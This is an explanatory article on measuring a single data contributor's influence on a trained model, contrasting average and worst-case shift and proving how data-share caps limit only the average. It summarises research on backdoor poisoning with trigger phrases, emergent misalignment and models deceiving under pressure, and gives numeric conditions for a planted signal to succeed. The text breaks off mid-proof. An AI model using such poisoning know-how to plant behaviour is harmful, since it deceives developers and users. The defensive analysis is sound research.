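# Average and worst-case measures of one contributor's influence on a trained model

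## What does it mean for a contributor to influence a model?

A contributor is a person or group that supplies some of the examples on which a developer trains a model. Large models have a great many contributors, including authors of web pages, forum users, and contractors paid to write sample answers. A contributor's influence is the difference their examples make to the model's outputs. One can measure it as the average change over the inputs people ordinarily type, or as the largest change on any single input, and the two can differ by a factor of a hundred thousand. Under specific conditions, capping each contributor's share of the data limits the average change. The cap does not limit the largest change, because a contributor can use one rare phrase in all of their examples.

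Some contributors have a motive to influence a model. Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, give two examples: a marketing campaign that posts in shopping forums so that a language model will describe one product favorably, and a loan applicant who tampers with the records from which a bank's model learns. Contributors also have the opportunity, because people who build datasets invite in the outsiders whom ordinary computer security keeps out, as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) note in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*. An outsider can put text on the web, where a data-collecting program may pick it up, or send examples directly to a system that learns from its users, such as a spam filter.

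### From examples to behaviour

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. At each training step, the developer draws a batch of examples from the training data and computes the model's loss on it. The loss for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This loss is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p falls. The training software then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise as each parameter increased, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The process repeats with the next batch.

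A contributor's examples affect the model only through the training steps whose batches contain them. The contributor's data share, s, is the fraction of the training data that they supply. If the developer shuffles the data, the contributor also supplies a fraction s of each batch on average.

When nothing else in the data bears on a question, minimising this loss pulls the model towards giving each answer as often as it appears in the data. Suppose a question appears ten times, seven times with the answer yes and three times with no. A model that answers yes with probability p has an average loss of −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.7.

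Developers train large language models in stages. They first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text, mostly from the public web, and then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as instructions with good answers and harmful requests with refusals. A thousand examples can be a sizeable share of the fine-tuning data, even though they would be a negligible share of the pretraining data.

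A poisoned example is a training example that somebody wrote to change the model's behaviour, and all other examples are clean data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) made each poisoned document from up to 1,000 characters of ordinary public-domain text, followed by a fixed phrase, the trigger, and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. Models that trained on enough of these documents produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. A learned behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present is called a backdoor. In these experiments, 250 documents were enough to create one. They contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the tokens the largest model trained on.

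In further experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, and scored it with three numbers. The attack success rate is the fraction of inputs with the trigger on which the planted behaviour appears. Clean accuracy is the fraction of inputs without the trigger on which it does not appear. Near-trigger accuracy is the fraction of inputs with a phrase similar but not identical to the trigger on which it does not appear. An attacker wants all three near 100%. A backdoor that achieves this tends to pass ordinary testing because the test questions do not contain the trigger.

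### Training with the data and without it

The natural way to define a contributor's influence is to train the model once on all the data and once without the contributor's examples, then compare the results. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace the idea back to regression, where statisticians would drop one data point and refit the line. A training example's leave-one-out influence on a test input is the loss on that input after training without the example, minus the loss after training with it.

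A contributor usually supplies many examples, and adding up their separate influences gives the wrong total. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, a coherent group of examples often moves a prediction by more than the sum of its members' separate effects. If a contributor supplies a hundred near-identical poisoned documents, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, because ninety-nine remain. So measuring the contributor's influence requires removing all of their examples at once.

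Loss also can't be computed without a right answer, and a contributor can change what a model does without making it any more or less correct. Hanneke and colleagues define prediction stability, which measures only whether a prediction stays the same when somebody alters the data, not whether it is correct. We need a measure of this kind for the marketing campaign, because the campaign can change the model's reply even if there is no true answer to whether a kettle is nice.

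Total variation distance is such a measure. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, define it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. When the possible outputs form a list, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences. The shift at an input x is this distance between the model's outputs at x with the contributor's data and without it:

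> shift(x) = ½ · Σ over answers y of | P(y given x, with the data) − P(y given x, without the data) |

For example, a shopping assistant might be able to answer only yes or no when a customer asks whether a kettle is any good. Without the campaign's posts in its training data, it answers yes 70% of the time and no 30%. With them, it answers yes 85% of the time and no 15%. Each probability changes by 0.15, and half the sum of the two changes is 0.15, a shift of 15%. The shift is also the fraction of answers that still disagree when the two models' answers are paired to agree as often as possible, here 15 pairs in every 100. A shift of 0 means that the contributor made no difference at that input, and a shift of 1 means that the two models never give the same answer.

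The measure doesn't account for meaning. A model that switches from always answering "Yes." to always answering "Yes, it is." has a shift of 1. In practice, researchers pick an event they care about, such as the reply recommending the product, and compare its probability in the two models. The difference is a lower bound on the shift. Attack success rate works this way. If the planted behaviour appears on 90% of triggered inputs, and would practically never appear there without the poisoned examples, the shift averages at least about 90% over triggered inputs. Unchanged clean accuracy is weaker evidence that the shift is small, because it checks for one behaviour and the contributor might have changed another.

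Training is also random. The order of the examples and the starting values of the parameters vary from run to run, so the same data can produce noticeably different models. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the order of two examples. Standard estimators gave one of those examples a high influence in the first run and a much lower one in the second. The probabilities in the shift therefore have to cover the randomness of training as well as of answering, so each is the chance that a newly trained model, asked x, will answer y.

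Averaging over training runs hides how an effect varies between them. Panda and colleagues compare a data point whose removal raises accuracy by 0.1% in every run with one whose removal raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. The mean effect is the same, but which point matters more depends on whether the developer trains once or trains many times and keeps the best model. The shift has the same limitation, since it is 0.1 both for a contributor who changes every answer in a tenth of the runs and for one who changes a tenth of the answers in every run.

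Applying the definition directly also takes a lot of compute. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the number of training runs needed grows with the inverse square of the tolerated error, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many runs, and most people lack the resources for even one extra run of the largest models.

### Average, targeted and pointwise shift

There is one shift for every input, and the question of how much influence a contributor has needs some way of boiling these down. Write shift(x, C) for the shift at input x that a particular contribution C causes. Three summaries matter:

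- The average shift holds C fixed and averages shift(x, C) over inputs x drawn from ordinary use.
- The targeted shift finds, separately for each x, the contribution of the permitted size that would move the model most at x, and then averages those largest values over x.
- The pointwise shift holds C fixed and takes the largest shift(x, C) over all inputs x.

To get the highest average shift, a contributor must choose one C for all inputs. The targeted shift instead uses whichever permitted C gives the largest shift on each input, then averages over inputs, so it is at least as large as the highest average shift. The largest pointwise shift, taken over all inputs and all permitted C, is at least as large as the targeted shift, because an average cannot exceed its largest term.

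*Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) defines the risk from an attacker who knows the test question. It uses the targeted order, first finding the worst loss that any permitted change to the training data could cause on each test example, then averaging over examples. The shift has the same structure, except that it counts changes instead of errors. The paper also distinguishes an attacker who knows the random choices that training will make from a weaker one who does not. The shift matches the weaker attacker, because its probabilities already average over those choices.

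No contributor actually achieves the targeted shift across all inputs, since each has one contribution to make to one model. It describes the position of a user who might be the target and cannot tell. The pointwise shift is the harsher test, because it ranges over inputs that nobody would type by accident. A trigger phrase may have practically no weight in ordinary use, in which case it adds nothing to either of the averages, yet it can set the pointwise shift on its own. (The vocabulary in the field is not settled: Hammoudeh and Lowd use "pointwise influence" for the effect of one training example on one test input, with no largest value involved.)

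Wang and colleagues argue that it is worth measuring influence on every single input, not just on average. A statement about each input converts easily into a statement about the average, while the reverse is hard. Inputs also differ in how much data a model needs to get them right. A handwritten 1, for example, is usually easier to learn than a 6, an 8 or a 9, so we should expect these digits to withstand different amounts of poisoning, and an average hides the difference.

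The security literature makes a similar distinction. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, separates availability poisoning, which degrades a model on all inputs, from targeted and backdoor poisoning, which affect a small set. Availability poisoning usually shows up in standard performance figures because it lowers them. Goldblum and colleagues describe an early attack on the spam filter SpamBayes, in which the attacker packs spam messages with words from legitimate mail so that the filter starts to suspect legitimate mail in general. This produces a large average shift. They also cite an attack on speech recognition that alters how the system recognizes one particular digit spoken by one particular person, which could leave the average almost unchanged.

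### A thousand records in a million

A developer trains a question-answering model on 1,000,000 records, each a question with an answer. There are 100,000 questions, all equally common in the data and in use. One contributor supplies 1,000 of the records, so s = 0.1%. The other 999,000 are spread evenly over the questions, about ten per question, and those for the same question all have the same answer. The contributor always gives a different answer. The model gives each answer to a question with probability equal to that answer's share of the question's records, and records about one question don't affect the answers to any other.

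Both assumptions about the model are idealisations. The second resembles a task that Wang and colleagues call instance memorization, in which the labels of different inputs are unrelated, so a learner can only memorise them. Real questions overlap, and a real model will apply some of what it learns about one kettle to another.

There is some experimental support for the first. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would put 50% of the probability on the correct solution. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct one got between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the size of the model. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to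 the wrong solutions being slightly shorter, and on problems with solutions of equal length the range was 46.7% to 49.3%. When the errors were random, the largest of these models, at 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59.0%. With a differently built consistent rule, the correct solution also got more than half, 55.6% at that size. Proportional answering thus looks roughly right for consistent wrong answers, which are what a deliberate contributor would supply. But this is a single preprint on toy mathematics, and the figures come from an even split between right and wrong. The example extends the rule to a ratio of a hundred to one, so it is best treated as a device for doing arithmetic.

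The outcome depends on where the contributor puts the 1,000 records. If each record is split evenly across 100 different questions, the records cover all 100,000 questions and shift each one by about 0.1%. If all the records go to one question, they outnumber its ten ordinary records by a hundred to one and shift it by about 99%. The other questions do not move, so the average shift is about 0.001%. Placing one record on each of 1,000 questions gives a result between these two.

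| Where the 1,000 records go | Average shift | Pointwise shift |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 100,000 questions | about 0.1% | about 0.1% |
| One record on each of 1,000 questions | about 0.09% | about 9% |
| All on one question | about 0.001% | about 99% |

The targeted shift is about 99% in every row, because it depends on what 1,000 records could do to each question in turn. From the first row to the last, the average shift falls a hundredfold and the pointwise shift rises nearly a thousandfold, while s stays at 0.1%. A developer who tracked only the average shift would rank the contributor who completely controlled the model's answer to one question as the least influential of the three.

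## How far does a cap on data share limit the average shift?

In all three arrangements of the thousand records, the average shift was at most 0.1%, the contributor's data share. More generally, if a model gives each answer as often as its training data does, no arrangement of a contributor's records can push the average shift above the data share s. Real models depart from this rule in several ways, and the average shift can then be ten or more times s.

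### The proof

Let p be the ordinary data, meaning the records that everybody else supplies, and let q be the contributor's records. Write p(x) for the fraction of ordinary records about input x, and p(y given x) for the fraction of those that give the answer y. The same notation applies to q. The training data as a whole is then the mixture

> m = (1 − s)p + sq

and the contributor's local share at x, their fraction of the records about x, is

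> L(x) = s·q(x) / m(x)

A model that reproduces the frequencies in its data behaves as if it picked a random record about x and copied the answer. With probability L(x) it picks one of the contributor's records, and otherwise it picks an ordinary one:

> P(y given x, with the data) = (1 − L(x))·p(y given x) + L(x)·q(y given x)

Without the contributor's data, the probability is p(y given x). The two differ by L(x) times the gap between q(y given x) and p(y given x). Taking half the sum of the absolute differences gives

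> shift(x) = L(x) × (total variation distance between the contributor's answers at x and the ordinary ones) ≤ L(x)

because the distance never exceeds 1. The shift equals L(x) when the contributor never gives an answer that the ordinary records also give.

The average of L over the training inputs is exactly s, wherever the contributor puts their records, because m(x)·L(x) = s·q(x) and q(x) sums to 1 over all inputs.

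The training inputs include the contributor's own, though, and the average shift concerns ordinary use. If ordinary use looks like p, we need the average of L over p instead. Rearranging the mixture gives p(x) = m(x)·(1 − L(x))/(1 − s), so

> average of L over p = (s − average of L² over m) / (1 − s)

The average of L² is at least the square of the average of L, which is s². The right-hand side is therefore at most (s − s²)/(1 − s) = s. Equality requires L to be the same at every input, which happens only if the contributor writes about the same things as everyone else, in the same proportions. Concentrating the contributor's records on fewer inputs raises the average of L² and so lowers the average shift.

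This holds in the running example. If the 1,000 records are spread evenly over the 100,000 questions, their local share is 0.1% on every question. If 1,000 questions get one record each, the local share is 1/10.99, or 9.1%, on 1% of the questions, and the average over ordinary use is 0.091%. If all 1,000 records are on one question, the local share there is 99.0%, and the average over ordinary use is 0.00099%. Averaged over the training data instead, the local share is 0.1% in all three cases. In the last case, that one question makes up 0.101% of the training data, and 99.0% of 0.101% is 0.1%.

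Image classifiers follow the frequency rule fairly well. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, took a standard set of small photographs, relabelled 30% of the dogs as cats, and trained a network until it fitted every label, including the wrong ones. The network then labelled roughly 30% of new dog photographs as cats, while its predictions for the other classes were unaffected. They saw similar behaviour in kernel machines and decision trees. The rule holds only for dogs as a group, because a trained classifier gives any one photograph a single fixed label, but that is enough to bound an average.

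### When the learner amplifies

Many procedures respond to a contribution out of proportion to its share of the data. Adding one value of 1,000,000 to 1,000 values close to zero moves the mean from about 0 to about 1,000, even though the new value is only 0.1% of the list. Adding a billion instead would move the mean to about a million. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) notes that an adversary who changes a single sample can make the error of the mean arbitrarily large.

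One way to prevent this is to bound the contributions. If nobody may submit a number above 10, the newcomer can move the mean by only about 0.01. The other way is to use an estimator that ignores how extreme a value is. The median barely moves because the newcomer counts as one more value on the high side, whatever its size.

Robust statistics is the study of such estimators. Its classic model, which Peter Huber proposed in 1964, is the same mixture as m: in the notation of *Error bounds of Median-of-means estimators with VC-dimension* (2024), the data come from (1 − ε)P + εQ, where Q can be anything at all. (A harsher version lets the adversary read the clean sample and the estimator before tampering, which is closer to the position of a contributor who can see what everyone else has published.)

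Suppose the ordinary data follow a bell curve and a contributor with share s of the dataset puts all their values far above the rest. The median of the combined data is then the point with a fraction 1/(2(1 − s)) of the ordinary data below it. This makes the median about 0.00125 standard deviations too high at s = 0.1% and about 0.14 too high at s = 10%, so the contributor's influence is limited to an amount roughly proportional to their share. Collecting more data doesn't remove the error. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (2026) states more generally that when outliers may be arbitrary, no estimator's error shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

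This matters for models because each training step averages the gradients of the examples in a batch. *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018) replaces that average with a robust estimate. Contamination shifts an average in essentially one direction, so the method estimates that direction, applies a robust one-dimensional estimator along it, and keeps the ordinary average in all other directions.

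Amplification can also happen after training. People often run language models so that they always give the most likely answer. Suppose that on every question 50.04% of the ordinary records say "yes" and 49.96% say "no", and that a contributor with a 0.1% share always says "no", spreading their records evenly across the questions. This raises the share of "no" records to 50.01%. A model that answers in proportion to the records shifts by about 0.05%. A model that always gives the most likely answer switches from "yes" to "no" on every question, an average shift of 100%. Near-ties on every question are unrealistic, but the proof depends on how people run the model as well as on how developers train it.

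### Bounds on the average loss

Classifiers learn by minimising a loss, so we can ask how much damage a contributor can do to a loss-minimiser on average. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave an early answer. Their defender discards every example outside an allowed set, for instance those too far from the centre of their class, and trains on the rest. Let r be the number of poisoned examples per clean one, so that s = r/(1 + r). The argument has three steps:

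1. A loss is never negative, so the model's total loss on the clean examples is at most its total loss on the clean and poisoned examples together.
2. Training picked the model with the lowest combined loss, so the combined loss is at most that of any other model one cares to name.
3. For that other model, each poisoned example costs at most the largest loss that the allowed set permits.

Together they give

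> average clean loss ≤ (other model's average clean loss) + r × (other model's largest loss on any allowed example)

The bound holds when the loss on clean training data is close to the loss on new data and the filter keeps the clean examples that matter. The loss must also be convex, so that training cannot get stuck short of the minimum. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and Steinhardt and colleagues warn that an attacker might steer such a model into a bad local minimum.

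The damage is again proportional to the contribution, but the multiplier can be far greater than 1. If a learner minimised its error rate, each poisoned example could add at most 1 to the total loss. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) note in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that poisoning could then raise the clean error only slightly. But the error rate changes in jumps and gives training no gradient to follow, so developers minimise substitutes that keep growing as the model becomes more confidently wrong. An example far on the wrong side of the decision boundary therefore counts for much more than one mistake.

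Steinhardt and colleagues tested linear classifiers, which multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results. Their defender knew the true class centres, which is an unrealistic advantage. On two image tasks, telling 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, no attack they tried raised the test error above 4%, even with 30 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones (s = 23%). On IMDB film reviews, 3 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones (s = 2.9%) raised it from 12% to 23%. They attributed this to the many irrelevant words in the reviews, which leave an attacker plenty of room inside the allowed set.

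When the defender had to estimate the class centres from the poisoned data, the attack also succeeded on the image tasks. At 30 poisoned points per 100, the error on the digits rose from 1% to 40%. The estimated centres are means, so the poison could shift them, which weakened the filter.

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, asked why some tasks hold up and others collapse. They call an attack effective if it raises the error by more than the poisoning ratio, which is close to the notion of amplification here. They ran the best available attacks against undefended linear classifiers at 3 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones:

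| Task | Error before poisoning | Rise in error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 |
| Digits, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 |
| Census records (Adult) | 21.5% | 3.2 |
| Digits, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 |
| Dogs or fish | 0.8% | 7.9 |
| Enron e-mail, spam or not | 2.9% | 31.9 |
| Enron, without the borderline e-mails | 0.2% | 33.1 |

An answer can't go from right to wrong without changing, so the average shift is at least as large as the rise in error. On the Enron e-mails, a contributor with 2.9% of the data therefore causes an average shift of at least 32%, about eleven times their share. A task's error before poisoning doesn't reliably predict its resistance, since the census task starts with by far the highest error and is among the most resistant.

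Two properties of the data track the damage much better. One is how far apart the classes lie, relative to the spread within them, in the direction the classifier uses. The other is how far an allowed poisoned example can reach in that direction. Suya and colleagues prove a bound that multiplies the poisoning ratio by a loss that grows with this reach. Filtering the Enron data greatly shortened the reach, yet the attacks still raised the error by 25.6 points. Better features also seem to reduce the damage. When Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from stronger image networks, both properties improved and the rise in error shrank, with a correlation of −0.98. These are correlations, and the theory covers only linear models.

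In the running example, piling every record on one question made the average shift tiny. In a linear classifier, records piled in one place can have a large average effect, because all inputs share the same weights and the answers shift everywhere. Steinhardt and colleagues found that their strongest attack on the digits put most of its poison around a single point. The proof excluded such spillover by assuming that the answer to x depends only on the records about x.

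### When people ask about different things

The proof also assumed that ordinary use looks like the ordinary data. Suppose instead that no input is more than c times as common in use as it is in the training data. L averages s over the training data, so its average over use is at most c·s.

A contributor can reach this bound. Suppose all 1,000 of their records are about the kettle question, and a shop that sells the kettle installs the model. If 5% of the shop's customers ask that question, it is 49.5 times as common in use as in training. The bound is then 49.5 × 0.1%, or 4.95%, and the actual average shift is 5% × 99.0%, also 4.95%. The average shift is 5,000 times as large as before, with the same data share, because different people are using the model.

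*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows how much measured influence can depend on the choice of inputs. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of ordinary chat and programming answers that contained undisclosed security holes. They then asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and counted the harmful or malicious answers. With plain questions, the rate was below 0.4% for GPT-4o and below 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix. When the researchers added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure code, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% with insecure code at only 20% of the mix. A developer who averaged over plain questions would therefore have found almost no influence, even though a company deploying the same model with a code template would have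 seen a large effect.

The effect also occurs with data other than code. After fine-tuning on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient, GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the plain questions. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were harmful.

### When narrow data changes behaviour broadly

In the fish experiment the influence stayed near its source, but it can spread further. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers can start giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) propose that a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, some of them unpleasant. In their account, fine-tuning strengthens an unpleasant character because that is an easy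 way to make bad advice more probable, and the model then acts like that character in other ways too. As evidence, they found a pattern of internal activity linked to such characters in GPT-4o. Amplifying it made the original model malicious, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models better behaved.

The bound does not cover this kind of spillover, because the shift can be large at inputs where the contributor's local share is zero. Three studies address how much bad data this takes. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues kept the fine-tuning set at 6,000 examples and mixed correct with incorrect answers from the same field. Dubiński and colleagues diluted insecure code with general chat. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, mixed wrong medical advice into a standard set of everyday instructions, then tested whether the model would contradict its own beliefs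 under pressure, for example when selling a harmful product.

| Bad data | Good data | Fraction of bad data at which answers elsewhere changed |
|---|---|---|
| Subtly wrong health advice | Correct health advice | 25% |
| Insecure code | Secure code | 75%, mildly |
| Insecure code | General chat | Hardly at all, up to 90% |
| Wrong medical advice | Everyday instructions | 1% (honesty score down 25% in Qwen2.5-7B and 8% in Llama-3.1-8B) |

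The results of the two code experiments may be compatible, because secure code does little to teach a model how to answer a question about making money, while general chat contains many suitable examples. With general chat in the mix, nearly all the data relevant to an ordinary question is good. This is only a plausible explanation, since the graders and question sets also differed.

The 1% figure would mean strong amplification, but it deserves some caution because the percentages are relative falls in a score and the test prompts apply a pressure that ordinary users rarely do. Results on a separate test of deception were uneven. Llama-3.1-8B deceived in 25.7% of cases after fine-tuning on clean data, 21.1% with 5% bad data, 30.6% with 30%, and 26.7% with 50%. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose more steadily, from 18.9% with clean data to 22.8% with 2% bad data and 25.0% with 5%, but it was 21.7% before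 any fine-tuning. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports substantial dishonesty from 1–5% bad data, with less at lower fractions. This adds some support, though the report draws on mathematics, code and medicine, the same three fields as Hu and colleagues.

Some of the change may be unrelated to bad content. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this area, describes models fine-tuned on harmless but peculiar preferences. Of their coherent answers, 5.9% met the criteria for misalignment when the preferences were aesthetic and 4.5% when they were scatological. These results are as relevant to measuring influence as the others, because the shift counts change of any kind. However, they suggest that a misalignment rate of a few percent after training on bad data is weak evidence that the bad content mattered.

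A useful cap on data share has to apply to each stage of training separately. The fractions above are all fractions of the fine-tuning data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model only on 5,900 short examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to 44 test questions were then misaligned. The questions were meant to draw out such answers, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower. The 5,900 examples were a negligible share of all the data the model had trained on, so a cap on the share of all the data would have let one person write the whole set.

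A cap on data share also ignores how strongly each record affects the model. When Paulo and colleagues trained on 5% of a bad-advice set, the misalignment rate ranged from 20% to 60%, depending on which 5% they chose. They mixed in no good data, so the result doesn't show the effect of dilution, but a contributor who knew which examples had the strongest effect could shift the model more under the same cap.

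The proof assumes that the developer shuffles the training data. Without shuffling, a small share of the data can have a large effect if it comes last. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues started with a version of GPT-4o that 6,000 examples of insecure code had made misaligned, and removed almost all of the misalignment with about 120 examples of secure code. Those examples were 2% of the fine-tuning data, and they changed behaviour broadly because they came last. A harmful contributor who controlled the end of training might cause misalignment with a similarly small share.

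### What the cap guarantees

We can put the conditions into one inequality. Suppose the contributor's data causes a shift of at most a·L(x) + b at every input x. Here a is the amplification, which is 1 for a model that reproduces frequencies, and b is the spillover, the shift at inputs the contributor never wrote about. If no input is more than c times as common in use as in training, then

> average shift ≤ a·c·s + b

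If a = 1, b = 0 and the model's use resembles the ordinary data, the average shift is at most s, whatever the contributor writes. Capping s at 0.1% then guarantees an average shift of at most 0.1%.

A developer sets s, and has to count all the accounts of one person or coordinated group together, because ten contributors at the cap can jointly reach ten times the share. The developer can estimate c by comparing what users ask with what is in the training data, but nobody can determine a and b in advance. The attacks on 1s and 7s give no evidence that a is above 1, while the Enron results can be explained only by a large a, a large b, or both. For GPT-4o on plain questions, b seems close to zero when the insecure code is mixed with general chat, but it may not be zero for Qwen2.5-7B at a 1% share. Since b can depend on s, lowering the cap may also reduce spillover, although Dubiński and colleagues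 found individual questions on which harmful answers became rarer as the share of insecure code rose. The inequality concerns one contribution's effect averaged over many inputs, so it puts no comparable limit on the targeted shift or the pointwise shift.

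## Why does the same cap leave single inputs unprotected?

The average shift stays at or below s because the local share L(x) averages at most s over ordinary use. At any one input, L(x) can be far higher. Writing out the mixture in the denominator gives

> L(x) = s·q(x) / ((1 − s)·p(x) + s·q(x))

For any s above zero, L(x) rises towards 1 as p(x), the fraction of ordinary records about x, falls towards zero. If the contributor supplies k records about x and everyone else supplies n, L(x) is k/(k + n), whatever the size of the whole dataset. The only person to write about x therefore has a local share of 100%, even in a dataset of a trillion records.

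This is why a trigger phrase works so well. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues were a tiny part of the training data, but presumably almost all of the documents that contained the phrase. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data would copy the poisoned documents whenever the phrase appeared. One poisoned record would be enough for such a model if no other record contained the phrase, but real networks usually need more.

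A contributor can supply most of the records for an input even if it also appears in the ordinary data. If they put every record on x, then q(x) = 1, and L(x) exceeds one half whenever p(x) is below s/(1 − s). At s = 0.1%, that covers any input that makes up less than about 0.1% of the ordinary data. In the running example, each question makes up 0.001%, so the contributor can outnumber everyone else on any one question they choose.

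### Between the average and the single input

A contributor can't have a large local share on every question at once. Suppose the local share L(x) is at least t on a fraction f of ordinary use. Those inputs alone add at least f·t to the average of L, which the cap limits to s, so f is at most s/t. With s = 0.1%, a contributor can have a local share of at least 10% on at most 1% of use, and a local share of at least 50% on at most 0.2%.

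The exact maximum is slightly lower. L(x) ≥ t is the same condition as t(1 − s)·p(x) ≤ (1 − t)s·q(x). Adding this up over the inputs where it holds, and using the fact that q sums to at most 1, gives

> f ≤ (s/(1 − s)) × ((1 − t)/t)

At s = 0.1%, a contributor can have a local share of 50% on at most 0.1% of use, or 100 questions. The contributor reaches this limit by putting 10 records on each of 100 questions that have about 10 ordinary records each. Averaged over all 100,000 questions, the shift is 0.05%.

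Similar reasoning applies to a slice of ordinary use, such as all the questions in one language or about one town. If the slice makes up a fraction f of use, its inputs add f times their own average shift to the overall average, so the average shift within the slice is at most s/f. Once f is below s, this bound exceeds 100% and gives no information. The largest value that a contributor can actually achieve is s/(s + (1 − s)f). For a cap of 0.1%, the figures are:

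| Questions in the slice | Fraction of use, f | Bound s/f | Largest achievable average shift in the slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.001% | 10,000% | 99% |

There is no sharp line between ordinary inputs and triggers. A person who only asks about one town's buses has a much weaker guarantee than the user base as a whole, even if nobody uses a secret phrase.

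### The choice of average

An average over inputs depends on how much weight each input gets. The same 1,000 kettle records cause almost no average shift in ordinary use, an average shift of 4.95% among the shop's customers, and a shift of 99% for a person who will ask only that question. The pointwise shift is the largest average that any choice of weights can produce, because all the weight can go on the worst input.

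The contributor has weights too. Let w(x) be how much they care about the model's answer at x, with the weights adding up to 1, and let K be the largest value of w(x)/p(x). Somebody who cares about everything in proportion to ordinary use has K = 1. Somebody who cares only about a fraction f of ordinary use, and evenly within it, has K = 1/f. Suppose that their satisfaction with each answer is a number between 0 and 1, and that they are deciding whether to answer their questions honestly or not. Misreporting changes the model's output distribution at x by at most L(x), so it can't raise their expected satisfaction there by more than L(x). Therefore

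> gain from misreporting ≤ Σ w(x)·L(x) ≤ K × Σ p(x)·L(x) ≤ K·s

If the contributor can also change which questions they write about, the bound doubles to 2K·s, because their honest and dishonest records can affect different inputs.

With a cap of 0.1%, a person with K = 1 gains at most 0.1%. Even a little effort in writing false answers, or a small risk of losing an account, would outweigh that. If the effort or risk is as bad as losing 1% of satisfaction, misreporting can be worthwhile only when K is above 10. For someone whose concerns are spread evenly, that means caring about less than a tenth of ordinary use. A kettle maker who cares about one question has K = 100,000 and can gain 99%.

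Tightening the cap doesn't solve this. At 0.01%, the kettle maker still has 100 records against 10, a local share of 91%. At one record, the smallest contribution anyone can make, the local share is 9%. So the cap discourages misreporting by people with broad concerns and does little about people with narrow ones, such as the marketing campaign that Hanneke and colleagues describe. (Differential privacy, by contrast, limits the gain for every set of weights at once.)

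### Planting a signal

The argument so far assumes a model that reproduces frequencies. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for a classifier that always gives the most likely label. They were thinking of freelancers who coordinate to influence the platform that rates them, and they don't regard these freelancers as attackers. Here, a coordinated group counts as one contributor, and s is the group's combined share.

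The group agrees on a mark, such as an unusual piece of formatting, and a target label. Each member takes an ordinary record, adds the mark to the input and changes the label to the target. Success is the fraction of ordinary inputs that the trained classifier gives the target label once somebody adds the mark. It depends on:

- ξ, an upper limit on how often marked inputs occur in the ordinary data. Hardt and colleagues call this the uniqueness of the signal, so a more distinctive mark has a *lower* ξ.
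- Δ, the largest lead that any other label has over the target among ordinary records with a marked input. It is at most 1.
- e, the classifier's slack. The classifier gives the most likely label under some distribution whose total variation distance from the training data is at most e.

The theorem is

> success ≥ 1 − ((1 − s)/s)·Δ·ξ − e/(1 − e)

With s = 0.1%, Δ = 1 and e = 0, success is at least 99% if the mark occurs in one ordinary record in 100,000. At one in 10,000 it is at least 90%, and at one in 1,000 the bound falls to 0.1%, which is practically no guarantee. A share of ξ/(0.1 + ξ), roughly ten times the mark's frequency, is enough for 90% success. There is no minimum share, because the group can always choose a rarer mark. Marks are also easy to find. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey that restates the theorem, gives hidden watermarks in images and subtle changes of syntax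 as examples.

The proof for e = 0 starts with a single marked input x. The target label wins there if the group's records outweigh the lead of the strongest rival, which in terms of local share is

> L(x) > (1 − L(x))·Δ(x)
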